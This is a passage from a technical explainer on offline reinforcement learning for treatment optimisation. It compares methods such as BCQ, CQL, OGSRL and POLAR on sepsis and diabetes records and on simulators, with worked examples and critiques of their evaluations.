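Now suppose a network fits all these figures correctly but also returns 75% for withholding the evening drug from the sixty, the same guess that the additive model made earlier. The maximum takes 75% in place of 70%, and the morning value of withholding becomes

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 75\% = 81\%.$$

The policy now also withholds the drug in the morning. Any guess above 73.3% would have led to the same choice. If only 30% of the sixty would really survive untreated, survival among patients who start with low pressure falls from 80% to 54%. Although the morning decision had plenty of data for both options, 300 patients and 100, it went wrong because one evening cell was empty.

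Sepsis records have up to 20 decisions, and the same error can occur at each one. According to *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), studies of treatment have still relied almost entirely on methods designed for learners that can try things out. A popular one is the double deep Q-network (DDQN), which uses one copy of the network to pick the treatment that looks best and an older copy to estimate that treatment's value. This reduces overestimation from noise, because the copies are unlikely to make exactly the same random errors. But both copies learned from the same records, so they can easily share a wrong guess about a treatment that the records lack.

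### Leaving out treatments that doctors rarely chose

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as a remedy, limits the maximum to treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give. The original method handled continuous actions and used a second network to propose actions like those in the data. For a fixed list of treatments there is a simpler version. The analyst first fits a model $\hat\pi_b$ of the doctors' propensities, and the policy then chooses

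$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)\; >\; \tau \max_{\tilde a} \hat\pi_b(\tilde a \mid s)} Q(s,a).$$

A treatment qualifies if its propensity is more than a fraction $\tau$ of the propensity of the most common treatment. The maximum in the training target is also taken only over qualifying treatments. With $\tau = 0$ nearly every treatment qualifies, and with $\tau$ close to 1 the policy copies the doctors' most common choice.

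For the sixty patients in the invented unit, the propensity of withholding the drug is zero, so BCQ excludes that option. The evening value goes back to 70%, and the policy gives the drug in the morning. In the state where the AI Clinician recommended a dose used 6 times over one used 161 times, the ratio is 3.7%, so a threshold of 10%, for example, would exclude the rarer dose. The minimum count in ICU-Sepsis excluded a dose that doctors gave half the time if the state was uncommon. A relative threshold avoids this problem.

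The method depends on an accurate propensity model, and Luo and colleagues found that such models are least accurate for rare treatments, which are the ones the threshold is meant to screen. The threshold also either excludes a treatment or leaves its estimated value unchanged, so a treatment just above it keeps its full estimated value even if that estimate comes from very few patients.

### Lowering the values instead

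Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps every treatment on the list but changes what the network minimises during training. In the version that Nambiar and colleagues used, the objective amounts to

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, E_{s}\Bigl[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, E_{s,a,s'}\bigl[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\bigr].$$

The last term is the ordinary one, which pulls the Q-values of recorded treatments towards their targets. The logarithm is a smooth approximation to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers high values. The term after it raises the values of treatments in proportion to how often doctors gave them. $\alpha$ sets the weight of these two terms.

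Setting the derivative to zero for one treatment in one state gives the size of the adjustment:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right], \qquad \mu(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{\tilde a} e^{Q(s,\tilde a)}}.$$

A treatment loses value if $\mu$, its share under a policy that favours high Q-values, exceeds $\pi_b$, its share among the doctors' choices. In the AI Clinician state discussed earlier, with rewards between −1 and 1, the rare dose had an average of 1.00 and made up 0.95% of choices, while the common dose had an average of 0.84 and made up 25%. If $\mu$ is 4% for each, an equal share among 25 doses, then $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the rare dose to about 0.7 and raises the common one to about 0.9, which reverses their ranking. For a treatment that no one received, $\pi_b$ is zero and the equation has no solution, because nothing limits how far the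 penalty lowers the value. In a network the value stays finite, since the same weights also have to fit other patients.

The adjustment depends on a treatment's share of choices, not on how many patients received it. With the same $\alpha$, a dose given to 6 of 632 patients is penalised as much as one given to 600 of 63,200, although 600 patients are good evidence. Methods that penalise uncertainty directly, such as POLAR, treat these two cases differently.

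### Diabetes visits in Singapore

Nambiar and colleagues tested CQL on a registry of people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, with 1,302,461 visits by 71,863 patients. At each visit the doctor could leave the prescription alone, raise or lower a dose, or start a drug from one of ten groups. The reward was 1 if HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was at most 7% at the next visit, minus 2 for a severe episode of low blood sugar and minus 4 for a complication or death.

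Doctors most often left treatment unchanged, at 64% of visits, and made their rarest choice at 0.01%. They left it unchanged at 51.2% of visits where HbA1c was above the target. Nambiar and colleagues suspect clinical inertia, meaning that doctors fail to step up treatment because they lack time or expertise. CQL trained on such data will tend to recommend no change, because its objective favours the choices doctors made most often.

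To fix this, they resampled the training visits. In the strongest version, they drew visits with replacement until all 13 options were equally frequent, which cut the most common option's share to 12% of what it had been and multiplied the rarest option's share by 776. Resampling within each option does not change the record of what happened after it, but it raises a rare option's apparent propensity and so shrinks CQL's deduction. It adds no information, because it only repeats existing visits, and the rarest option had on the order of a hundred in the whole registry.

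| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Treatment stepped up when HbA1c too high | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1$ | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 |
| CQL, $\alpha$ tuned, equalised sampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |

The agreement figures are the clearest result. DDQN recommended more treatment for nearly every patient, mostly new drugs. It also broke safety rules more often. One rule forbids starting metformin-type drugs in patients with very poor kidney function, and DDQN's recommendations complied with it in 90% of the relevant visits, compared with 99.3% for plain CQL. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern, because new drugs were rare in the records and there was little data to correct overestimates of their value.

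The estimated values are much less trustworthy. A ten-point gap between CQL and the doctors would mean two or three fewer complications or deaths per patient, even though the policy made the same choice as the doctors at most visits. More likely, the weights are higher for patients who were doing well and whose doctors therefore changed nothing, much as they were for the healthiest patients under the no-drug sepsis policy. With about 18 visits per patient and 1.5% agreement, the estimate for DDQN can have almost no data behind it. The table also doesn't settle whether resampling beats a smaller $\alpha$, as Nambiar and colleagues conclude it does. When they restricted each policy to options that the safety rules allow, the score for equalised sampling fell to 4.7 while the score for $\alpha = 0.1$ stayed at 5.5. A milder form of resampling, which only thinned out the common options, then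 scored highest at 5.8, but the results varied by more than a point between three random splits of the patients.

On 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, both resampling and a smaller $\alpha$ led CQL to recommend the highest doses of fluids and vasopressors more often. Doctors usually chose the lowest dose of both, so this change may correct undertreatment. But the AI Clinician also recommended large doses that doctors rarely gave, and Ji and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt those recommendations.

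### Ordinary treatments that lead to unusual patients

BCQ and CQL constrain each decision separately. If a litre of fluid over four hours is a common choice for patients with low blood pressure, a policy may give a litre at every four-hour step without violating the constraint. After eight steps the patient has received eight litres, perhaps more than any patient in the records received, because doctors changed course after three. The policy then has no data on similar patients, and the propensity model that should restrict its choices is unreliable for the same reason.

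Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, tried to prevent this by restricting states and treatments together. Their method, OGSRL, first treats each recorded combination of patient measurements and doses as a point in space and looks for the smallest region of a certain shape that leaves out no more than a chosen fraction of the points. (The experiments used a simpler approximation that checks how near a point is to the recorded ones.) A guard $\hat g(s,a)$ is then 1 for a point outside the region and 0 for a point inside.

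The method then learns a model of how patients change from one step to the next and lets the policy practise on simulated patients. The policy maximises reward under the constraint

$$E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_h \gamma^h\, \hat g(s_h, a_h)\Bigr] \le \bar c,$$

which caps the expected number of steps outside the region, with later steps counting less. In the fluid example, the policy would have to stop before the patient leaves the region. Two further constraints concern health and require the policy to limit time with oxygen saturation below 92% or very low urine output. Yan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a policy that meets the guard's constraint will probably stay inside the region for a chosen number of steps.

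The study compared methods with and without the guard on the same 18,923 sepsis stays. The reward was the inverse of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, so healthier patients had higher rewards.

| Method | Agreement with doctors | Average total reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | 73.5 | 6.3% |
| CQL | 79% | 93.3 | 4.9% |
| CQL with guard | 91% | 110.3 | 5.5% |
| OGSRL without guard | about 0% | 7.7 | |
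| OGSRL | 55% | 111.0 | 1.4% |

Without the guard, the policy trained on simulated patients chose doses that almost never matched the doctors'. A learned model makes errors where the records have little data, and a policy that searches for high rewards will find those errors. On two-dimensional maps of the states each policy reached, plain CQL also strayed outside the records, and the guard kept every method close to them. This is good evidence that the guard limits where patients end up.

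The estimated fall in mortality from 6.3% to 1.4% is harder to trust. No patient received these treatments, so the estimate depends on what can be learned from the same records, and a reduction of nearly four fifths would be extraordinary for a change in two doses. Adding the guard to CQL also raised both its reward and its estimated mortality, so the two measures are inconsistent. The guard does not address confounding either. It can establish that similar patients received a similar dose, but the doctors may have had an unrecorded reason for giving it. Because the guard checks one step at a time, it can also allow a full course of treatment that no patient ever followed.

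### Invented diseases with a known answer

A simulator lets researchers test a policy on as many simulated patients as they like. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates fictitious diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms that only roughly indicate the state. A patient gets at most eight courses of treatment, and the best possible total score is 100. A simulated doctor knows how well each treatment works on average but not which state the patient is in. The doctor switches when a treatment fails and avoids treatments that worsen severe symptoms.

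The main training data came from simulated trials with 131,072 patients per disease. Treatments were assigned at random, with better ones more likely, so positivity held by design. Averaged over eight diseases, CQL scored 78.0, an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) 75.2 and the simulated doctor 39.3. With this good coverage, CQL's conservatism added less than three points over DQN. CQL also caused fewer adverse events than the doctor, 20 per 10,000 patients compared with 31.

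The table shows the results for one disease when the data changed. Besides CQL and DQN, it includes plain imitation; implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded treatments; and TD3+BC, which penalizes departures from the recorded treatment.

| Method | 131,072 trial patients | 2,048 trial patients | Records of the simulated doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 77.0 | 52.9 | −59.6 |
| CQL | 79.4 | 38.1 | 54.3 |
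| IQL | 76.5 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 15.4 | 49.5 |
| Imitation | 24.4 | | 41.5 |

The simulated doctor scored 47.8 in this disease and random treatment scored 8.3. In the doctor's records, the same kind of patient nearly always got the same treatment, and the DQN trained on them did far worse than random. Only CQL and TD3+BC beat the doctor when trained on these records. In the small trial, only the DQN beat the doctor, and CQL scored 41 points lower than in the large trial. The small trial was close in size to the largest real trial of this type, which had 2,876 patients. Conservatism seems to help when treatments are missing, but to hurt somewhat when the data are randomised but few.

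We can learn little from this result about errors that spread from later value estimates to earlier ones. Hargrave and colleagues tried several values of the discount $\gamma$. CQL did best with zero, which removes the maximum from the training target, and the DQN did best with 0.1. In these diseases the right treatment usually cures at once, so planning ahead hardly matters. The DQN's collapse must have come mostly from choosing treatments whose values it overestimated.

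Hargrave and colleagues also used EpiCare to check off-policy evaluation, with another 131,072 trial patients per disease, 34 times the number in Gottesman and colleagues' test sets. For imitation policies, three of the four importance sampling estimates were typically off by 2.3 points. For CQL, the typical error was 10.7 points with weighted importance sampling, 37.7 with ordinary importance sampling, and 106.4 with a regression model of the returns. The regression model scored every CQL and DQN policy above 100, the highest score a patient can earn. An error of about ten points is small next to CQL's 39-point lead over the doctor, but weighted importance sampling did not separate better CQL policies from worse ones. Its estimates had a correlation of −0.33 with the true scores, though the true scores lay close together, which made this a hard test. Still, the estimates were accurate only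 for policies that mostly repeated what was in the data.

### Simulated sepsis patients

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on OGSRL, built the *MedGym* simulator from real records. They fitted a separate model to each of 110 MIMIC-III patients, combining simple equations for how organs affect each other with a neural network that corrects them. A policy sets oxygen, vasopressors and fluids every 4.8 hours for four days. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99, so errors could propagate back through 20 decisions.

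Policies already trained on each simulated patient generated the data, with small random changes to the doses. Wang and colleagues then trained DQN, CQL and a guarded CQL on these records alone. Their guard is cruder than the one in OGSRL. It penalises any combination of patient and treatment that lies too far from the centre of the data, so it would treat a gap in the middle as well covered. The table gives the average SOFA score (lower is better) for ten test patients after four days.

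| Method | Trained on the patient's own records | Trained on ten similar patients | Trained on 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The policies that produced the data scored 5.16, and no learned policy matched them. They are a harder standard than ordinary care because each had trained on the patient it treated. DQN was the worst of the learned policies in every column, and its treatments differed most from those in the records. The guard helped CQL when the records came from the same patient or from similar ones, but made no real difference when they came from 100 patients. Only the larger gaps between policies mean much, because there were ten test patients and their scores typically differ by about a point.

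Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator built from records cannot show what an untried treatment would do. Each patient received one course of treatment, so the simulated response to any other is an extrapolation. MedGym can therefore be used to rank learning methods in simulation, but not to confirm that a policy would help patients.

### Copying the doctors' mistakes

Critics object that a policy that stays close to practice will also learn what is wrong with practice. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for a particularly dangerous case. When a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop aggressive treatment, the records show a very sick patient whose drugs are being withdrawn, as with the man with the lung tumour whose notes Ji and colleagues read. A network may learn from such records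 to withdraw drugs from very sick patients.

Ren and Liao altered patients' measurements, for example by raising lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, and compared the resulting changes in recommended doses with sepsis guidelines. One model, a Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the opposite of what the guidelines advise. A second model, which combined CQL with a filter on treatments and propensity weights, did not make this error. The audit does not show which of the three helped, but it is evidence that CQL does not always copy the error. Ren and Liao add that fitted Q-evaluation and measures of agreement with doctors cannot detect the problem. One weakness of the audit is that raising lactate while leaving everything else unchanged may create patients unlike any in the records.

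Yan and colleagues argue that doctors' individual decisions are usually safe but seldom form the best long-term plan, so a policy can improve on doctors by combining choices they already make. EpiCare's results partly support this. When trained on the simulated doctor's records, imitation scored 41.5 and CQL scored 54.3, while the doctor scored 47.8. CQL's 6.5-point gain over the doctor was only about a fifth of its gain when trained on data from the large randomised trial. Staying close to the doctor kept CQL from collapsing as the DQN did, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement.

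How much a policy can improve on doctors' decisions depends on whether doctors treat similar patients differently. In Singapore, doctors left treatment unchanged at about half of the visits where blood sugar was too high and changed it at the other half. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, comparing their outcomes can show which choice was better, and a policy can learn not to leave treatment unchanged when changing it works better. If doctors had left treatment unchanged at all of these visits, there would be no patients to compare with, and no setting of $\alpha$ or $\tau$ could reveal the mistake.

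## POLAR: penalising recommendations the data cannot support

BCQ and CQL judge a treatment by the share of doctors' choices it accounts for, regardless of how many patients that share is based on. Other pessimistic methods estimate the uncertainty of each treatment's value directly, then rank treatments by a low plausible value instead of the average.

### Ranking treatments by their lower bounds

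In one patient state, the AI Clinician preferred a dose that 6 of 6 patients had survived to one that 148 of 161 had survived. A confidence interval takes the number of patients into account. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true survival rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate among $n$ patients and $z = 1.96$, the lower end of the interval is

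$$L = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If every patient survived, this reduces to $n/(n+z^2)$.

| Dose | Survivors | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 148 of 161 | 92% | 87% |
| Rare | 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% |
| Rare, with 100 times the records | 600 of 600 | 100% | 99% |

The common dose has a higher lower bound than the rare one. The rare dose would have needed about 25 consecutive survivors to overtake it. In the last row, CQL would penalise the dose as heavily as before, but the dose's lower bound rises to 99%.

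This method can still recommend a rare dose, which a minimum count would exclude. If only 80 of the 161 patients given the common dose had survived, its lower bound would be 42%, below the rare dose's 61%. The method would then recommend the rare dose on the basis of six survivors, because the common dose is known to have poor results.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof of what the method guarantees. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of treatment $a$ and $L(a)$ its lower bound. Let $a^*$ be the best treatment and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound. If the bounds are correct, then $R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$, and therefore

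$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The loss from choosing by lower bounds is at most the difference between the best treatment's true value and its lower bound, regardless of uncertainty about the others. If the common dose is the best one and 92% of patients would survive on it, choosing by lower bounds reduces survival by at most five percentage points, however little the records contain about the other 24 doses. The guarantee is weak if doctors hardly ever tried the best treatment.

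The proof needs all the lower bounds to hold at once. Each Wilson bound fails about 2.5% of the time, so with 25 independent doses there is a 47% chance that at least one fails. Widening the intervals enough to correct for this lowers the two bounds to about 83% and 39%, which leaves their order unchanged. Wider intervals do not correct for confounding, which could bias an estimate based on 600 survivors as much as one based on six.

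### How POLAR works

With repeated decisions, a treatment affects both the outcome and the patient's later states, so a lower bound on a survival rate is not enough. Zhang and colleagues' POLAR extends the idea to $K$ decisions, conditioning on the full treatment history instead of making the Markov assumption.

POLAR first fits a separate model $\hat P_k(\cdot \mid h_k, a_k)$ for each decision $k$, which predicts the patient's next state from the history $h_k$ and the treatment $a_k$. The reward is a known function of the history, the treatment and the next state, such as the negative of an organ failure score, so the fitted model also gives an expected reward $\hat r_k(h_k, a_k)$.

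Then it attaches an uncertainty $\Gamma_k$ to each pair of history and treatment. With high probability, this number must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \bigl|\hat p(s') - p(s')\bigr| \le \Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)$$

for all histories and treatments at once, where $\hat p(s')$ is the model's probability that the patient's next state is $s'$ and $p(s')$ is the true one. The left side adds up the differences between the predicted and the true probabilities. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have nothing in common. If the model puts survival at 70% and the truth is 60%, the difference is 0.1 for survival and 0.1 for death, or 0.2 in total.

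Next comes the penalty. POLAR replaces the expected reward with

$$\tilde r_k(h_k,a_k) = \hat r_k(h_k,a_k) - c\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k),$$

where $c$ sets the degree of pessimism.

Finally, POLAR searches for the best policy in the penalised model. It starts with a policy that gives every treatment the same probability. In each round, it calculates the Q-values of the current policy and multiplies each treatment's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Treatments with high penalised values gain probability. In the simulations, 20 rounds were enough.

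The invented intensive care unit shows what the penalty does. Suppose it is $1/\sqrt n$ for a treatment that $n$ patients with the same history received, and 1 if nobody did. For the sixty patients with low blood pressure all day, the additive model put survival without the evening drug at 75%, compared with 70% with it. The penalty lowers the first figure to −25% and the second to 57%, so the policy gives the drug. (The penalised numbers are scores and no longer probabilities.)

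The penalty also lowers the values of the morning choices. Without it, and without the 75% guess, giving the drug to patients with low morning pressure had a value of 80% and withholding it 78%. With the penalties for both decisions included, the values are 64% and 53%. The gap grew from two points to eleven because 300 patients had received the drug and only 100 had not. Pessimism therefore favours the more common treatment even where both have fair support.

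### Calculating the uncertainty

For a linear model of the next state, $s_{k+1} = W_k\,\phi_k(h_k,a_k) + \text{noise}$, the uncertainty has an explicit formula:

$$\Gamma_k(h,a) = \min\Bigl\{2,\; 2C_2\sqrt{\phi_k(h,a)^{\top}\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi_k(h,a)}\Bigr\}, \qquad \Lambda_k = \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_k(h_i,a_i)\,\phi_k(h_i,a_i)^{\top} + \lambda I.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is a list of numbers that describes the history and the treatment, and $\Lambda_k$ adds up these descriptions over all patients. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps $\Lambda_k$ invertible, and $C_2$ depends on the noise, the number of state variables and, slightly, the sample size. The square root is small if many patients had similar descriptions and large if few did. If the description only marks which cell of a table a patient belongs to, the expression under the root is $1/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of patients in the cell.

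In other linear models, patients from several cells jointly support an estimate for a cell that contains nobody. The additive model calculates the missing survival rate in the invented unit from three groups of untreated patients, with 400, 20 and 30 members. The expression under the root is then

$$\tfrac{1}{400} + \tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 0.086,$$

the same as for a cell with about 12 patients. The penalty falls from 100 points to 29. Withholding the drug now scores 46%, which is still below 57%.

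With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, however, withholding would score 72% and giving the drug 69%. POLAR would then recommend withholding the drug from a group in which all 6,000 patients had received it. The formula measures the uncertainty of the coefficients assuming the model is right. It does not account for low pressure all day being far more dangerous than the risks from each part of the day added together, and more data of the same kind only make the penalty smaller.

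Zhang and colleagues also give a version based on Gaussian processes, which predict a patient's next state from similar patients. Its uncertainty estimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction, which grows as the nearest records get further away. A region with no records therefore keeps a large penalty, as long as the similarity measure separates it from the regions with data.

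### Coverage of the best policy

Whether POLAR can find a good policy depends on how well the records cover it. For the linear model, the partial coverage coefficient at decision $k$ is

$$C_k = \sup_{u \neq 0}\; \frac{u^{\top} E_{\pi^*}\bigl[\phi_k\phi_k^{\top}\bigr]\,u}{u^{\top} E_{\text{data}}\bigl[\phi_k\phi_k^{\top}\bigr]\,u}.$$

The numerator describes the patients as they would be under the best policy $\pi^*$, and the denominator describes the patients in the records. The coefficient is the ratio for the combination of features $u$ that is most common under the best policy relative to the records. For a table, it is the largest ratio of a cell's share of patients under the policy to its share in the data.

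Suppose that "treat when low" is the best policy in the invented unit. Its evening cells are these:

| Morning pressure and treatment | Evening pressure and treatment | Share under the policy | Share in the records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, no drug | normal, no drug | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| normal, no drug | low, drug | 10% | 7% | 1.43 |
| low, drug | normal, no drug | 26.7% | 10% | 2.67 |
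| low, drug | low, drug | 13.3% | 8% | 1.67 |

The coefficient for the evening is 2.67. For "never treat" it would be infinite, because that policy brings 24% of patients into a cell that has no patients in the data. This is not a problem as long as "never treat" is not the best policy, because POLAR's theory requires $C_k$ to be finite only for the best one.

Full coverage is much harder to achieve. Jiang and Xie point out that if every sequence of treatments leads to a different state, the coefficient for the worst-covered policy is at least as large as the number of sequences. With two treatments and 18 decisions, the coefficient is at least 262,144, however the doctors chose treatments. They also show that when the records do not cover the best policy, pessimism still guarantees that the learned policy will do nearly as well as any policy the records do cover.

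### The error bound

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\tilde V(\pi)$ its value in the penalised model. The shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \bigl[V(\pi^*) - \tilde V(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\tilde V(\pi^*) - \tilde V(\hat\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[\tilde V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

The last bracket is the amount by which the model overrates the learned policy. In the AI Clinician this was probably large, since the search favoured treatments whose recorded outcomes were good by chance. Pessimism makes the bracket zero or negative. An error of size $\Gamma_k$ in the predicted next state can inflate the expected future reward by at most $\Gamma_k$ times the largest total reward still to come. If $c$ is at least that total, the penalty is at least as large as the inflation. This holds for every policy, so the penalised model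 does not overrate the one the search selects.

The middle bracket shrinks as the search runs for more rounds. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which the penalty undervalues the best policy. Zhang and colleagues bound it by a weighted sum of the uncertainties patients would encounter under the best policy. As in the proof for a single decision, uncertainty about treatments outside that policy's path does not affect the bound.

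For the linear model, with enough rounds, the bound on the whole shortfall is of order

$$\frac{K^2\sqrt{\log n}}{\sqrt n}$$

for $K$ decisions and $n$ patients, plus a term that shrinks faster. Halving the error takes about four times as many patients, and keeping it constant while doubling the number of decisions takes about 16 times as many. The coverage coefficient is hidden in the constant. It enters through its square root, so a coefficient of 100 does as much damage as losing 99% of the patients.

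Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learning method, there is a case in which the error is at least a constant times $K^2/\sqrt n$ with probability at least one quarter. Apart from the logarithm, POLAR's dependence on $K$ and $n$ is therefore as good as possible for this class of problems. In the cases used to prove the bound, doctors choose treatments completely at random. The bound therefore shows how error grows with the number of decisions when positivity holds perfectly, but not how much error missing treatments add.

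Two conditions in the proof matter for medical records. One is that the data cover every direction of the features. For a table, this means no cell has probability zero, which is sequential positivity again. If a cell is structurally empty, its uncertainty stays at 2 however many patients the records contain, and the general bound gives $K^3$ in place of $K^2$. The error still shrinks with more patients if the best policy avoids the cell.

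The other condition is that the number of features grows at most linearly with the number of decisions. The practical version of POLAR for linear models fits separate coefficients for every sequence of treatments. With 25 possible doses, there are 15,625 sequences after three decisions. A constant large enough to account for that many sequences would make the bound useless for a hospital database.

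For Gaussian processes the guarantee is weaker and depends on how smooth the true relationship is. At moderate smoothness, halving the error takes 16 times as many patients, instead of four times as many.

### Simulated patients with better and worse coverage

Zhang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated patients with three decisions, two treatments, and a state made up of two numbers. The reward came only at the end, and the best policy scored 1. The simulated clinicians chose the best treatment with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55, independently at each decision. The number of patients ranged from 50 to 20,000, and the team repeated each setting 100 times with penalties $c$ of 0, 5, 10, 50 and 100.

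| Probability of the best treatment | Patients who got it all three times | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | Every penalty beat no penalty, at all sample sizes |
| 0.75 | 42% | With 200 patients, 50 did best; 0 and 100 did worse |
| 0.55 | 17% | 0, 5 and 10 did best; 50 and 100 did worse, especially in small samples |

The penalty had the largest effect when clinicians usually chose the same treatment. With 200 patients and a 0.95 probability of receiving the better treatment, only about ten patients receive the inferior one at each decision, so its estimated value is noisy and the search can easily overrate it. At a probability of 0.55, many patients receive each treatment, and a large penalty mostly obscures real differences in outcome. As the samples grew, the results for different penalties converged because the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

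The theorem sets $c$ to the largest total reward, which is about 40 in this simulation. This protects against the worst case, but most datasets need a smaller penalty. If the program scales the uncertainty as the theorem does, 40 is close to the best value at 0.75 and much too high at 0.55.

In small samples POLAR did better than five other methods, including a double deep Q-network, a model-based pessimistic method that assumes the same dynamics at every decision, and a method that imitates clinicians. Ordinary Q-learning on full histories caught up at 100,000 patients. POLAR still came out ahead when the team tested it with the wrong model by fitting a Gaussian process to the linear data. This was a mild test, because a Gaussian process can approximate a linear relationship well.

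The Q-network hardly improved with more data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring patients' histories, but that cannot be the reason. In their simulation, the next state depends only on the current state, the treatment and the decision number, so earlier history adds no information.

A more important limitation is that the clinicians' most common choice was the best treatment in all three simulated settings, so favouring common treatments always moved the policy in the right direction. None of the settings resembles the Singapore registry, where doctors left the prescription unchanged at half of the visits with high blood sugar. If the common choice is inferior, a large penalty will keep the policy recommending it until the records contain enough patients who received something else.

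### Sepsis with three decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested the Gaussian process version of POLAR on real records, using the first three treatment decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The treatments were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, 43 variables described the patient at each decision, and the reward was the negative of the SOFA score. They tried penalties of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They split the patients at random 200 times, each time using half for learning and the other half for evaluation.

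POLAR scored higher than the four methods it was compared with. Penalties of 5, 10 and 20 all improved on no penalty, and 20 scored highest. A penalty of 50 made the policy worse. A moderate penalty also did best in the simulation at intermediate coverage.

The doctors mostly gave little vasopressor at the first decision and more at the later ones, and POLAR's recommended doses followed the same pattern. The first recommendations from Q-learning without a penalty and from the AI Clinician varied widely, and both methods often recommended very large vasopressor doses, which Zhang and colleagues consider dangerous. This comparison covers only the overall mix of doses, and a policy can match the doctors' mix while giving the doses to the wrong patients.

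The scores come from importance sampling on the same hospital's records. A patient's treatment is much more likely to match the policy throughout three decisions than throughout 18. If doctors gave the policy's dose 30% of the time at each decision, about 220 of the 8,130 test patients would match throughout. At 10%, only about eight would. Zhang and colleagues report average scores but no effective sample sizes, so either situation is possible. Averaging over 200 splits keeps the result from depending on one particular split, but every split draws on the same 16,265 patients and the same doctors' habits.

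### What researchers cannot check

A researcher who applies POLAR cannot calculate the coverage coefficient, since it depends on the best policy and on how patients would respond to it. Jiang and Xie make the same point about coverage coefficients in general, and note that this rules out a penalty based directly on the coefficient. POLAR can run without the coefficient because it calculates its uncertainties from the records, but the researcher does not learn whether the resulting policy is close to the best one or only the best of what doctors happened to try.

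If the uncertainties are valid and $c$ is as large as the theorem requires, the learned policy's value in the penalised model is a lower bound on its true value. A hospital could compare this bound with the average result under its own doctors, and the policy would be worth a trial if the bound were higher. Few policies would pass this test with many decisions and a large penalty. The bound is no longer guaranteed if $c$ is reduced below the required size to make a policy look better.

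Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several values of $c$ and choosing one by cross-validation, which means learning on part of the records and scoring the policy on the rest. The score must come from off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the policies with rare treatments that a small penalty allows. Picking the highest score among five penalties also slightly overstates the chosen policy's value, as happened when the AI Clinician's developers picked the best of 500 candidates.

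### Setting the penalty by probability

In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid tuning $c$. They first showed how much the choice of $c$ matters, using an earlier pessimistic method for linear models whose penalty has the same square-root form as POLAR's. In a simulation with two treatments and one decision, the loss varied strongly as $c$ went from 0 to 10, at different levels of noise and coverage.

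Their own Bayesian method fits a model of the outcome with parameters $w$ and calculates a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameter values is given the data. The researcher chooses a probability, usually 90% or 95%, and the method forms a region that contains the true parameters with that probability. For each history and treatment, it finds the lowest prediction that any parameters in the region produce. The policy chooses the treatment whose lowest prediction is highest. When there are several decisions, the method starts at the last one and uses its lower bounds as rewards for the decision before.

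For a linear model with $p$ parameters, the lowest prediction in the region works out to

$$L(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\hat w - \sqrt{\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(p)}\;\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\hat\Sigma\,\phi(s,a)},$$

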